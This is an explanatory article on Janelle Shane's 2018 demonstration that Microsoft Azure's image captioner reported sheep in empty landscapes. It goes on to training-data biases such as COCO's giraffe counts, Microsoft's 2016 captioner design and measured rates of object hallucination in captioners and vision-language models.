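# Janelle Shane's 2018 finding that Microsoft Azure's image captioning reported sheep that were not there

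## The March 2018 post: sheep reported in empty fields and missed elsewhere

On 2 March 2018 Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, showed on her blog AI Weirdness that Microsoft's image-labelling service reported sheep in photographs of green hillsides that contained none. The service is part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. A customer sends it a picture, and it returns a sentence and some keywords describing the contents. The same post, titled "Do neural nets dream of electric sheep?", also gave examples of image-labelling programs calling real sheep cats or dogs when the sheep were indoors, in cars or in somebody's arms.

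Shane has a doctorate in electrical engineering. According to PCMag's *AI Makes The World A Weirder Place And Thats Okay*, her day job was making computer-controlled holograms and devices for steering light at Boulder Nonlinear Systems. Neural networks were her hobby, and by 2018 she was somewhat known for training them to invent paint colours ("Burf Pink") and names for guinea pigs. "I'm not a neural network researcher," she said in UC San Diego's *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017), and she said her goal was humour. The sheep post was also a comic demonstration. Shane had technical training, but she could see no more of Azure's workings than any other customer.

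A neural network is a program that learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. It turns a picture into numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic units and produces a label. The network is trained on pictures that people have already labelled, called the training data. A procedure compares the network's label with the person's and adjusts the units slightly to reduce the error. No one gives the network a definition of a sheep, so it may learn any rule that produces the right labels for the training data.

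Azure described photographs with tags, which are single words such as "sheep", and captions, which are sentences. A program that writes captions is called a captioner.

### The empty landscapes

In her 2019 book for general readers, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, Shane recalls that Microsoft's service usually identified things correctly, including clouds, subway trains and a child doing skateboard tricks. One day she noticed it tagging sheep in pictures that had none.

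The post shows three such pictures. Azure's caption and tags for the first reported sheep, so Shane zoomed all the way in and inspected every speck. A distant sheep may be only a few pixels wide and easy to miss, but she found none. Azure also tagged the second picture with sheep. Shane happened to know that there had been sheep nearby, though none in the frame, so the tag was a rather good guess about the place but wrong about the photograph. She gives the third picture as another example and adds that the network "hallucinated sheep every time it saw a landscape of this type".

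The best-known wording of the error is "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside". Shane quotes it in *The art of asking nicely*, a July 2021 post on AI Weirdness, as Azure's caption for a picture she does not otherwise identify, and the drawings in her book have almost the same caption. The wording is detailed for a description of an empty field, since it includes both several animals and what they are doing.

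The service also tagged the second picture "rainbow", though there was no rainbow in it. Shane guesses that this was because the scene was wet and rainy, and the network had not learned that the band of colours is the essential part. This helps her case. People often photograph rainbows in that sort of weather, so the tag suggests that the problem was probably not specific to sheep.

Where a caption and a tag both reported sheep, they may reflect a single mistake. According to Microsoft's *Computer Vision API (v3.0)*, the reference for a later version of the service, the software bases its description on tags and returns them with it. If the 2018 version worked the same way, a wrong "sheep" tag could have led the caption to mention sheep too.

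### Sheep in unlikely places

Shane writes in the post that the programs found sheep easily in fields and on mountainsides but went wrong when the sheep were somewhere odd. She considers and rejects the possibility that a service that reports sheep in empty fields is just reporting sheep everywhere.

Shane asked on Twitter for pictures of sheep in unusual places. People sent her their photographs, and she ran them through image-labelling programs and posted the results in a Twitter thread. The day after the March 2018 post appeared, Lexica (2018) borrowed the wording of her request for the title of a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter, *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?*

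Azure labelled sheep indoors as cats, and sheep on leashes as dogs. It also labelled sheep or goats as dogs when a person held them in their arms. It labelled sheep in cars as dogs or cats, and could label sheep in water as birds or even polar bears. It labelled sheep painted orange as flowers. Goats that had climbed trees were labelled as birds, or possibly giraffes. Shane connects the giraffes with a rumour that Azure's training data contained too many of them.

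Most of these wrong answers are sensible guesses based on the setting. An animal photographed indoors is often a cat, one on a leash is usually a dog, and one in a tree is usually a bird. The orange sheep are different because the paint changed the look of the animal itself. The sheep's appearance may also have mattered in other pictures. A sheep in somebody's arms is partly hidden and in an unusual posture, and a swimming sheep may show little more than its head. So the photographs do not isolate the effect of setting, even though the jokes all depend on it.

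A reader in the MetaFilter discussion, posting as Huffy Puffy, gave Azure a painting of Jesus holding a lamb and pasted in the raw output. The caption was "a man talking on a cell phone", with a confidence score of 0.467 out of 1. The sixteen tags included "cellphone", "mountain" and "food", but no lamb, sheep or other animal. A shorter list with scores gave "person" 0.984 and "cellphone" 0.869. Presumably, men in everyday photographs are most often holding phones. The test is weak evidence because the service was built for photographs, not paintings, but it does show that Azure itself missed a lamb in somebody's arms that same week.

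The captions came with scores. Microsoft's *Image descriptions* gives the caption "a city with tall buildings" as its sample output, with a score of about 0.485, so a score below one half was apparently not unusual. Shane does not discuss the scores for her hillsides, which would have shown whether the software rated its sheep as near-certain or as the best of several poor options.

### Which program made which error

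Near the end of the post, Shane invites readers to try Azure themselves and mentions that she mostly used another program, NeuralTalk2, for the Twitter thread. NeuralTalk2 was research software unconnected to Microsoft. It was the successor to NeuralTalk, the code that accompanied *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2015), a paper from Stanford.

Some retellings omit that one-sentence note. Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) reprinted the post with the note included, but the summary at the head of Slashdot's *Do Neural Nets Dream of Electric Sheep?* leaves it out and goes straight from the Azure hillsides to the indoor cats. Techstrong.it describes a single network throughout and misreports the goats in the trees as sheep.

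The omission affects the argument as well as the attribution of the captions. The errors on empty hillsides suggest that a green landscape is enough to produce the word "sheep", while the errors on sheep in cars and living rooms suggest that a sheep without the landscape is often not enough. Together they are good evidence that a network has learned the setting in place of the animal, but only if the same network made both kinds of error. If Azure made all the false reports and NeuralTalk2 made all the misses, the evidence against each would be incomplete.

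The book partly remedies this. Shane writes that Microsoft's product tended to label sheep as dogs or cats when they were in cars, in living rooms or in people's arms, and that it identified sheep on leashes as dogs. It also labelled goats in trees as giraffes, while "another similar algorithm" called them birds. She does not name the other algorithm, but it is most likely NeuralTalk2. The table shows her two accounts side by side.

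| What the picture showed | Label Shane reports in the post | Program responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Green landscape, no sheep | Sheep | Azure (post and book) |
| Wet landscape, no rainbow | Rainbow | Azure (post) |
| Sheep indoors | Cats | Azure (book, which has dogs and cats) |
| Sheep in a person's arms | Dogs | Azure (book, which has dogs and cats) |
| Goat in a person's arms | Dogs | Not stated |
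| Sheep on leashes | Dogs | Azure (book) |
| Sheep in cars | Dogs or cats | Azure (book) |
| Goats in trees | Giraffes | Azure (book; the post implies it) |
| Goats in trees | Birds | A second program, probably NeuralTalk2 |
| Sheep painted orange | Flowers | Not stated |
| Sheep in water | Birds or polar bears | Not stated |

The book may not be fully reliable on this, because it came out more than a year after the post, simplifies for a general audience, and attributes to Azure several errors of the kind Shane had collected in a thread made mostly with NeuralTalk2. But the two accounts can both be true, since she could have run the same photograph through both programs. Her aside about the birds also suggests that she was keeping track of which program had made which error. It seems reasonable to accept the book's attributions but not to extend them to other errors. The orange flowers and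 the polar bears, in particular, may well be NeuralTalk2's errors, and attributing them to Microsoft would be a guess.

### Shane's explanation, and how far the pictures support it

One wrong caption is enough to prove that a product on sale can make the mistake, and the post supports that point well. Shane shows three pictures, reports a close inspection of one of them, and tells readers where they can repeat the test.

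Shane writes that the mistake happened "every time", but she does not say how many landscapes she tried. If she tried only the three in the post, three errors out of three would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a service that reported sheep in only about 37 per cent of such landscapes, because 0.37 cubed is about 0.05. Thirty out of thirty would raise that lower limit to about 90 per cent. If one of the three was the picture that prompted her to investigate, it should not count. In the book, she writes more mildly that the service "tended to see sheep" in lush green fields.

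The Twitter pictures are weaker still as a measure of frequency. Shane asked for unusual photographs, and a thread of funny mistakes would tend to leave out correct captions, such as a sheep in a car that a program called a sheep. The post also has no comparison set. A basic one would have included ordinary pictures of sheep in fields, to show how often the programs succeeded, and pictures of beaches, streets and deserts without sheep, to show how often the programs reported sheep when there was no grass to prompt it.

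Shane attributes the errors to the way neural networks match patterns. In her account, Azure's trainers gave it many hand-labelled pictures, many of them containing sheep, and it learned a rule that fitted those pictures without picking out the animal. She describes this rule in two slightly different ways. Early in the post, she says "sheep" has come to mean "a sort of treeless grassiness". Later, she says the networks report sheep when they detect patches of furlike texture and a lot of green, and cats when they detect fur and kitchen shapes. An empty hillside is enough to produce sheep under the first description, but the second requires something in the hillside that looks like fur.

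Several commenters on Slashdot in effect argued for the second version. One pointed to objects sticking out of the ground in one picture, which could pass for legs, and to white rocks in a creek bed in another, which could pass for wool. Another took off their glasses and saw sheep in the first photograph too. If they were right, the network was detecting pale blobs on grass, so it was poor at identifying sheep but was still responding to something in the field. Shane's "every time" is weak evidence against this, since each landscape would have needed its own look-alikes, but nobody can check without the other landscapes. The same commenter also wondered whether location data stored with the photographs had influenced the captions, which the post does not rule out either.

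Shane inferred these rules without access to Azure's training data or to the network itself. In the book, she introduces her proposed rules, that green grass means sheep and that fur in cars or kitchens means cats, with the words "I couldn't know for sure". To tell whether the network is responding to grass or to sheep, a tester has to vary one while holding the other constant across many images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls for this kind of systematic test.

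In the 2021 post on AI Weirdness, Shane mentions that she had removed all the sheep from the picture Azure captioned as a herd of sheep on a lush green hillside. Azure gave the edited picture the same caption. Because the rest of the scene stayed the same, this comparison is better evidence about the cause than three separate empty landscapes. The caption for that picture did not depend on the sheep, though it could still have depended on the grass, the slope, some pale stones, or traces left by her editing.

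## Visual Chatbot and the giraffes: questioning a research system

Azure gave Shane a caption and some tags, but she could not ask it how it had arrived at them. In June 2018 she tried Visual Chatbot, an academic demonstration that answered a series of questions about any picture a visitor gave it. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and Virginia Tech built it. *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) presented it as the first "visual chatbot".

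### Conversations about a hidden picture

The training pictures came from COCO, Microsoft's public collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions and outlined objects. For each picture, Das and colleagues paired two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in a live text chat. The questioner saw only a one-line caption and had to ask questions to imagine the scene better, while the answerer saw both the caption and the picture. They stopped after ten questions and ten answers. The researchers had first tried showing the questioner a heavily blurred picture as well, but people asked about pink patches, so they used only the caption. Version 0.9 of the resulting dataset, VisDial, had 1,232,870 question-answer pairs covering about 123,000 photographs.

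The system learned to take the answerer's role. One network turned the picture into numbers and another did the same for the question. A "memory bank" held the caption and every earlier question with its answer, and the system gave most weight to the entries that best matched the new question. It then wrote its answer one word at a time. In the researchers' video of the demonstration, it drew each word at random according to the probabilities it had calculated, instead of always choosing the most likely one, so the same question about the same picture could get different answers.

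A visitor's picture came without a human caption, so the program had to write its own. In training, people had written all the captions, and most were true. A false caption would go into the memory bank just as a true one would, and later answers would build on it. That may be why Shane found that the chatbot reacted to confusion by "digging itself a deeper hole".

### A bird in the snow, and bunnies that can fly

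In a post on AI Weirdness dated 21 June 2018, Shane describes the chatbot reporting animals in pictures of rocks and of a stick lying on dirt. It captioned the picture of the stick "a bird is standing on a rock in the snow". She explains that most of the training pictures had a person, an animal or some other object in them, so the system may never have processed a picture of only rocks.

The way Microsoft's researchers and their collaborators built COCO supports this. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of things, such as "dog + car", and reports an average of 7.7 labelled objects per picture. Such a search will rarely find a bare stick. The picture of the stick was probably out-of-distribution, meaning that it differed systematically from the images the system was trained on.

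Unlike some of the other programs Shane tested, Visual Chatbot did not report sheep that were not there. She does not say how many empty hillsides she tried, but the result suggests that not every system of the time would make this error. The chatbot did mislabel goats in trees, as the programs in her March post had.

This time Shane could ask the chatbot why, but its answers were not much use, because it also said that dogs have horns and that birds do not fly. It answered "no" to "do bunnies fly?" and "yes" to "can bunnies fly?" It almost always answered "yes" to questions of the form "Do ... have ...?", including whether bunnies have spaceships and lightsabers.

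Shane suggests that the chatbot may have been answering many of these questions at random. If the public version chose its words at random, as the one in the video did, this could be literally true, and a single pair of bunny questions cannot separate the effect of the wording from chance. The "Do ... have ...?" pattern is better evidence that wording mattered, since she saw it repeatedly. Asking this system about bunnies in general is also a little unfair. The Mechanical Turk workers had asked about particular pictures, so the training data had few general questions, if any.

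The chatbot also gave false reasons. When it could not name a colour, it would answer "it's a black and white photo so i can't tell", even when the photograph was in colour. The sentence probably came from answerers who were looking at black-and-white photographs. Das and colleagues noticed many replies such as "I can't tell" in VisDial and hoped they would help build AI that declines to answer when it lacks the information. The system seems instead to have learned that this sentence often follows a question about colour, so there is no reason to trust its explanation of the goats either.

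### Too many giraffes to count

Visual Chatbot's best-known answer about giraffes is "too many to count", its reply when asked how many were visible. Chemistry World opens its review of Shane's 2019 book with this exchange. In a 2020 interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, Shane called giraffes a running joke in machine learning and said that "giraffe" seemed to be one of the answers an algorithm gave when it really didn't know. Over-reporting a rare sight is called "giraffing", a term Shane's book credits to the security researcher Melissa Elliott.

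The wording of the question probably accounts for much of the answer. People rarely ask how many giraffes are in a picture that has none. In training data made from human questions, the answer to "how many" is therefore mostly a positive number, and a system can learn to give one without using the picture. This is an example of a language prior, an expectation about which words come next that a system learns from text, independently of the image.

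The clearest measurements come from VQA (Visual Question Answering), an older collection whose question writers could see the picture. People rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless they can see one. Das and colleagues report that for VQA questions beginning "Do you see a...", always answering "yes", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image, gives an average accuracy of 87 per cent. Across all of VQA's yes-or-no answers, 61.40 per cent are "yes".

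But Visual Chatbot was trained on VisDial, not VQA. The people who asked VisDial's questions could not see the picture, and only 46.96 per cent of its yes-or-no answers are "yes". So the usual explanation, that people ask only about what is there, fits "do you see" questions in VQA much better than it fits VisDial.

The explanation may still hold for "how many" questions. VisDial's questioners could see the caption and tended to ask first about the things it mentioned, so a person would usually ask about the number of giraffes after reading that there were some. Das and colleagues' examples of the most popular answers in VisDial include 1, 2, 3 and 4 but not 0. "Zero" does occur in the data, though, so the system had at least some examples of the right answer. Counting how often "how many" questions were answered "zero" would help test the explanation.

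Researchers at Oxford got the same kind of answer about other absent things. In *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018) used a picture of a man and a woman sitting in the street in front of a mural. Answers from online demonstrations of the VisDial system and the group's own FlipDial included a baby's age ("about 2 years old"), a train's location ("on the road") and a count of three cows. The picture had no baby, train or cows. The researchers conclude that the data carry a hidden assumption that any question must relate to its picture.

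Tests without the picture also show how little it mattered. Das and colleagues gave their models 100 candidate answers to each question and measured how often each model ranked the human's answer first. The type of model used in the video did so 42.29 per cent of the time with the picture and 40.42 per cent without it. A simpler model that had the question but not the picture or the conversation did so 39.78 per cent of the time.

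Massiceti and colleagues built a deliberately crude method that matches answers to questions by statistical correlation. It used neither the picture nor the earlier conversation, and took about two seconds to train. It came close to the best neural networks on the average rank of the human reply, but it ranked that reply in the top ten less often, 58 per cent of the time against 68 to 72 per cent for the networks.

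These scores probably understate the value of the picture, because they count only the answerer's own reply as correct, though other candidates may be correct too. Still, if a system loses less than two percentage points without the picture, its training did little to reward checking whether the giraffes were there.

### Did the training data have too many giraffes?

The bias in the questions can explain why a question about giraffes gets a number, but not why a caption mentions a giraffe nobody asked about. For those captions, Shane had passed on the rumour that the training data contained too many giraffes. According to Chemistry World's summary, the reason her book gives is that a giraffe is such a rare and exciting sight that anyone who sees one is almost certain to take a photo.

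COCO's numbers fit the rumour. Ruiz, Salomon and Todt (2020) needed every giraffe image in COCO for the experiment in *Can Giraffes Become Birds?*, which tried to turn giraffes into birds. They counted 2,546 training images and 101 validation images, or about one in 47 of the roughly 123,000 photographs with outlined objects. COCO's annotation files list only 1,529 training images with sheep. The world has more than a billion sheep and about a hundred thousand wild giraffes, and most people see a giraffe only at a zoo. Giraffes are therefore heavily over-represented in COCO compared with how often people see the two animals.

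Lin and colleagues voted on candidate categories for COCO according to how common, useful and varied they were. They kept groups such as animals and vehicles roughly balanced, and dropped most categories for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find. They then searched for pictures of the remaining categories. They were not trying to match everyday life, so the number of giraffes partly reflects these decisions. It also reflects what was on Flickr, and the inclusion of giraffes at all gives some support to Shane's point about cameras.

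The number of giraffe photographs may not be the only cause. The comparison depends on what is counted. Sheep come in flocks, so COCO's training images contain about 9,200 outlined sheep and only about 5,100 giraffes. Dogs appear in 4,385 of the pictures, more than giraffes do, so a system that fell back on the most common animal would report dogs. The scenery in giraffe photographs may matter more than their number, if a picture of a goat in a tree shows similar leaves and branches. The rumour was also about Azure, not Visual Chatbot. COCO is a Microsoft collection, so it is plausible, but not established, that Azure's training data included it.

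A proper test would be to train the same system twice, once with most of the giraffe pictures removed, and count the giraffes each version reports in the same giraffe-free photographs.

### The giraffe without spots

On 31 July 2023, a giraffe at Brights Zoo in Tennessee gave birth to a calf with no spots. The previous spotless giraffe was probably a calf in Tokyo in 1972, so a system trained on pictures from the internet would have had almost no examples. Vision-language models, the successors to the captioners of 2018, take images and text as input and answer in text. That August, on AI Weirdness, Shane tried photographs of the calf on two of them, MMICL and InstructBLIP. Both ranked fairly high on the leaderboards of the time, and she chose them because their online demonstrations let her write her own questions. She called the experiment "very brief and entirely unscientific".

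MMICL kept returning the same description of a giraffe next to a fence in a zoo enclosure, even when Shane asked it to list something that was not in the image. She may have partly caused this, because the demonstration had no conversation mode and she was pasting the earlier exchanges into its instructions. Single questions produced more varied mistakes. MMICL once described a person's hand holding a tennis racket, and an answer about the giraffe's colour included "tan with brown spots".

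InstructBLIP fluently described two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a small pink umbrella, but much of the description was false. When Shane asked whether there was anything unusual about the giraffe's coat, it once replied that plain brown was a rare colour, which was nearly right. It didn't repeat that answer in a few more tries, and one of its later replies was that the giraffe appeared to be wearing a coat.

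She then asked InstructBLIP whether the giraffe was "striped, spotted, or plain", and it answered striped. When she put "spotted" first, it answered spotted, and she reports that it also answered spotted when "plain" came first. In a later interview, Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, Shane said that image-labelling algorithms had described a spotted coat "because that was just expected". That explains the answer "spotted" well enough, but not "striped", since giraffes are not expected to have stripes. The order of the words seems to have mattered more there, although the model was not simply repeating the first option, since it answered spotted when "plain" came first.

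Shane also asked InstructBLIP the same questions about a baby giraffe with ordinary spots, a kind of comparison missing from the sheep post. She got the same range of answers, including "striped" when that option came first. A few trials on one model cannot give an error rate, but in those trials the giraffe's actual coat made no visible difference to the model's answers.

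## Why a captioner reports absent sheep: system designs and measured error rates

In 2016, two years before Shane's post, Microsoft's research division published a detailed account of one of its captioners, *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild*. Tran, He and colleagues aimed to caption the kind of photographs people actually take, and they put the finished system online for anyone to use. They do not name Azure, but the similarities suggest that this system, or a descendant of it, ran the service Shane tried in March 2018. Both came from Microsoft, and both combined captions with detected words and confidence scores. Microsoft may have changed a good deal in between, but the paper is still the best available guide to how such a service could report sheep in an empty field.

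### Microsoft's published captioner

The captioner worked in stages, beginning with two classifiers, which are networks that score each of their labels separately. One had learned 700 visual concepts from COCO, and the other 1,500 kinds of object from pictures the team collected through commercial image search engines.

Both classifiers averaged their measurements over the whole picture before scoring the labels. In a photograph of one small sheep on a hillside, the hillside makes up most of that average. A classifier built this way can learn to raise its score for "sheep" when there is a lot of grass, and the design doesn't require it to locate an animal first.

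A language model trained on COCO's human-written captions then proposed candidate sentences. A ranking model converted the picture and each sentence into a list of 1,000 numbers and compared the lists. The system chose a sentence mainly by how closely its list matched the picture's, but also considered how many of the detected words the sentence included, so a falsely detected "sheep" could help a sentence about sheep win. The ranking model was probably a weak check on the classifiers, because it reused image features from the word-detection stage.

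The last stage gave the winning sentence a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score was below 0.25, the system replaced the sentence with the stock phrase "this image is about", followed by the highest-scoring concept. For a photo of an empty hillside, that concept might itself have been "sheep".

Tran and colleagues had three people rate each caption. "Bad" meant that it might mislead, through an error or by missing the point of the picture, and "embarrassing" meant that it was totally wrong or might upset someone. These are the ratings with the stock phrase switched on:

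| Source of the pictures | Excellent | Good | Bad | Embarrassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 51.8% | 23.4% | 22.5% | 2.3% |
| MIT photograph collection | 28.2% | 27.5% | 39.3% | 5.0% |
| Instagram | 23.3% | 24.6% | 47.0% | 5.1% |

The language and ranking models were trained only on COCO. About a quarter of the captions for COCO pictures were rated bad or embarrassing, compared with 44 per cent for the MIT pictures and 52 per cent for Instagram. A customer's holiday photograph of a hillside is closer to the MIT and Instagram pictures. A caption could be rated bad just for leaving out something important, so these figures don't measure how often the system reported objects that weren't there.

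The confidence score separated good captions from bad ones, but the cutoff of 0.25 was low enough for the average bad caption to pass. On the Instagram pictures, excellent captions had an average score of 0.59, good ones 0.51, bad ones 0.26 and embarrassing ones 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in each group. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 would have removed most of the bad captions, but also about half of the good ones. If the 2018 service used the same rule, we can infer only that a full-sentence caption about grazing sheep scored at least 0.25.

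NeuralTalk2, which Shane used for most of her Twitter pictures, had a simpler design. One network turned the picture into features, and a second generated the caption from them one word at a time, each word depending on the ones before it. The system produced no separate tags and had no ranking stage.

### Why "sheep" can be the best guess

Neither design has to malfunction to report an absent sheep. The following example uses invented numbers.

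If nine in ten hillside photographs in the training data contain sheep, the initial odds that a new one does are 9 to 1. Seeing no animal lowers those odds but doesn't rule sheep out, because they can be tiny or hidden behind a wall. If "no animal visible" is 0.3 times as likely when sheep are present as when they are absent, the odds fall to 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 to 1. A program that answered "sheep" here would then be right about 73 per cent of the time on photographs like those in the training data.

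Problems start when the program is used where sheep are less common. If only one in ten of a customer's hillsides has sheep, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same evidence lowers them to 1 to 30. The right answer is then "no sheep", by a wide margin. But the network does not receive the new starting odds, so it still answers as if they were 9 to 1.

This also means that Shane and the Slashdot commenters, who thought that stones might have passed for sheep, disagreed less than it seemed. In the example, grass alone is enough to cause the error, and pale stones would make it more likely. If pale blobs are twice as likely in hillside pictures with sheep as in those without, they raise the odds of sheep from 9:1 to 18:1.

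The same reasoning explains why a captioner can label a sheep in a kitchen as a cat. Suppose the training data has 200 kitchen photographs with a cat for every one with a sheep, and a woolly coat is 20 times as likely on a sheep as on a cat. Seeing wool reduces the odds in favor of a cat from 200:1 to 10:1, so "cat" is still the best guess.

Training adjusts a neural network's scores until they roughly fit how often each label was right for similar pictures. This can have much the same effect as the calculation above, although the network does not carry it out explicitly. We can't tell from the example whether Azure's training data was anywhere near this lopsided.

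### Misread scenery or a habit of wording

The captioner's vision stage may have treated the landscape as evidence of sheep, or its language stage may have added them because sentences about green hillsides often mention sheep. The second explanation would be a language prior, like the one behind Visual Chatbot's answers about giraffes.

In the system that Tran and colleagues describe, classifiers detected words in the image before the system composed a sentence. If Azure's tags also came from classifiers at that stage, a "sheep" tag on an empty landscape means that the mistake occurred in the vision stage. Once the system had "sheep" and "hillside", its language model could have added the herd and the grazing from the usual wording of captions.

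NeuralTalk2 outputs only a sentence, which doesn't allow this kind of diagnosis. When a program writes word by word, its early words can also limit the later ones. After "a herd of", the caption can hardly name anything but an animal, whatever is in the picture.

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues devised a test for the two causes of object hallucination, which means naming an object that is not in the image. For each hallucinated word, they measured agreement with the predictions of two other programs. One was given only the image, and agreement was the probability it assigned to the word. The other was given only the preceding words of the caption, and agreement was 1 divided by the word's rank among its predictions, so its top prediction scored 1 and its fourth scored 0.25.

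In one of their examples, a captioner described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The picture-only program predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the words-only program ranked "fork" first, so the mistake seems to come from learned word patterns.

The researchers then removed parts of one captioner, TopDown, step by step. The versions that named more absent objects tended to make mistakes that agreed with the words-only program, while those that named fewer made mistakes that agreed with the picture-only program. As a simpler captioner called FC was trained, its mistakes went from following the wording to following the picture, which suggests that it learned to write fluently before it learned to use the image much.

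If a captioner's mistake matches the output of a picture-only program, the vision stage is the likely source. But the test cannot distinguish a mistake caused by the background from one caused by an object that resembles a sheep, because a picture-only program can also learn to associate grass with sheep.

A later experiment suggests that wording can override what a system can get from the picture. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), Sun, Atarashi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, write 500 detailed descriptions, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the picture. It answered no about 10 per cent of the time. In those cases, the results from separate object-detection programs usually matched the direct answer, so some of the invented objects were probably not errors of vision.

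### How often captioners named absent objects

Shane's post could not give an error rate. Rohrbach and colleagues published one in the same year, for a range of research captioners tested on COCO photographs. Their measure is called CHAIR, and it comes in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

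One of the scored captions reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the picture has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so the caption scores 0.33 on the first measure and 1 on the second. The count covers COCO's 80 object types and a list of their synonyms. An object counted as present if people had either outlined it in the picture or mentioned it in a caption, because each source alone missed objects and so overstated the captioners' errors.

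Between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of captions named at least one absent object, depending on the captioner. The rate was 15.4 per cent for FC, which is probably the closest of them to NeuralTalk2. Such errors were therefore common in 2018, even on photographs much like the training data.

Furniture made up 20 to 50 per cent of the invented objects. For nearly every captioner, the most common one was a dining table, not a sheep, and it often followed the word "sitting". As in Shane's examples, most of the invented objects suited the scene, such as a surfboard on a beach.

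The researchers also tested the captioners on unfamiliar combinations of objects, using an existing split of COCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions had never occurred together in training. The share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4 to 11.3 per cent for TopDown and from 15.4 to 21.3 per cent for FC, and the absent objects now often included animals. The share fell from 7.4 to 6.2 per cent for Neural Baby Talk, but its object detector had been trained on images from the test, so the comparison was not quite fair.

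The usual way of scoring captions did little to discourage these errors. When TopDown was trained directly to maximise CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, its score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions naming an absent object also rose, from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. Including a likely word can raise the average score even if the word is wrong in some captions.

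Researchers still use CHAIR. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, report that four older open vision-language models named an absent object in 41 to 51 per cent of their descriptions before any correction. A longer description mentions more objects and has more chances to include a wrong one, so the per-caption figure is only comparable between texts of similar length and doesn't show that captioning has got several times worse since 2018.

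### Changing the object or the scene

None of these rates isolates the effect of the background on the captions. Controlled comparisons come closer, like the one Shane made by editing the sheep out of a photograph.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, took 50 yes-or-no questions on which vision-language models did well. They kept the pictures but changed the object in each question so that the correct answer clashed with what the scene suggested. For a picture of a cow in the countryside, the original question asked about a truck, which was absent and unexpected there. The new question asked about a sheep, which was also absent but plausible.

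The models were scored on a scale where guessing gets about 50 and perfect answers get 100. GPT-5 fell from 100 to about 61, and three smaller models fell from between 96 and 98 to about 58. The pictures had not changed, so poor image quality cannot explain the drop, but the choice of objects might explain part of it. A cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck, so a mistake there could come from confusing the two animals rather than from the field.

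In a larger version with 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. It missed about 29 per cent of the unexpected objects that were present and reported roughly one in eight of the expected objects that were absent. Li and colleagues selected these questions to be hard, so the figures overstate how often the model would fail on everyday pictures.

As a remedy, they tried training Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on 600 questions of the same kind, which raised its score slightly, from 79.6 to 82.8. In the hillside example, this is like adding pictures of empty fields to the training data.

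*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to Shane's edited photograph. The researchers used an image model to generate 124 scenes, each with one object that did not belong there, and then edited out another object that did belong. They asked vision-language models about both objects. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 85 per cent of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 89 per cent correctly.

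Those totals reflect both missed objects and reports of objects that had been removed. The published precision, recall and share of "yes" answers imply that GPT-5.2 reported the removed object about 4 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 about 8 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash about 19 per cent. Gemini had the best total because it missed far fewer of the objects that were there. By the same calculation, the 7-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, the model family that struggled with Shane's spotless giraffe, reported the removed object about 93 per cent of the time.

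Many of the questions included a misleading hint, such as a statement that the user was certain the object was not there, so the figures combine the effects of the scene and the false hint. Wang and colleagues also checked whether traces of image editing might prompt the false reports, a concern that applies to Shane's picture too. Across ten open models, they found no significant link between the strength of visible traces and the number of false reports, though their measure could have missed subtler traces.

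Moving an object into the wrong scene has a similar effect. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) uses altered photographs that place objects in scenes that suit them to varying degrees. It reports that the surroundings helped vision-language models identify objects that fitted the scene and made it harder to identify those that did not. Shane likewise observed that the captioner labeled a sheep indoors as a cat.

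Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average was 85.8 per cent, and visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. These results affect how one would repeat Shane's test today, although they cover simple tasks in general and aren't a rate of object hallucination. A model that correctly describes one empty hillside might still put sheep on the next, or on the same one at the second attempt.

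### What Microsoft's service uses now

Microsoft has replaced the captioner at least once since 2018. On 7 March, Microsoft (2023) announced that its vision service would use a new model called Florence. Microsoft trained Florence on billions of image-text pairs and used the new service to describe images for blind and partially sighted users of Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Image Analysis 4.0, the version built on Florence, became generally available that November (Lu, 2023, *Announcing general availability of Azure AI Vision Image Analysis 4.0 API*). It draws on more than 10,000 concepts and objects, according to Microsoft's *Analyze images with Azure Computer Vision Image Analysis 4.0*, compared with the 700 and 1,500 in the 2016 system.

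More training data probably includes more empty hillsides, but it does not necessarily reduce false reports of sheep, because people who describe photographs seldom mention absent animals.

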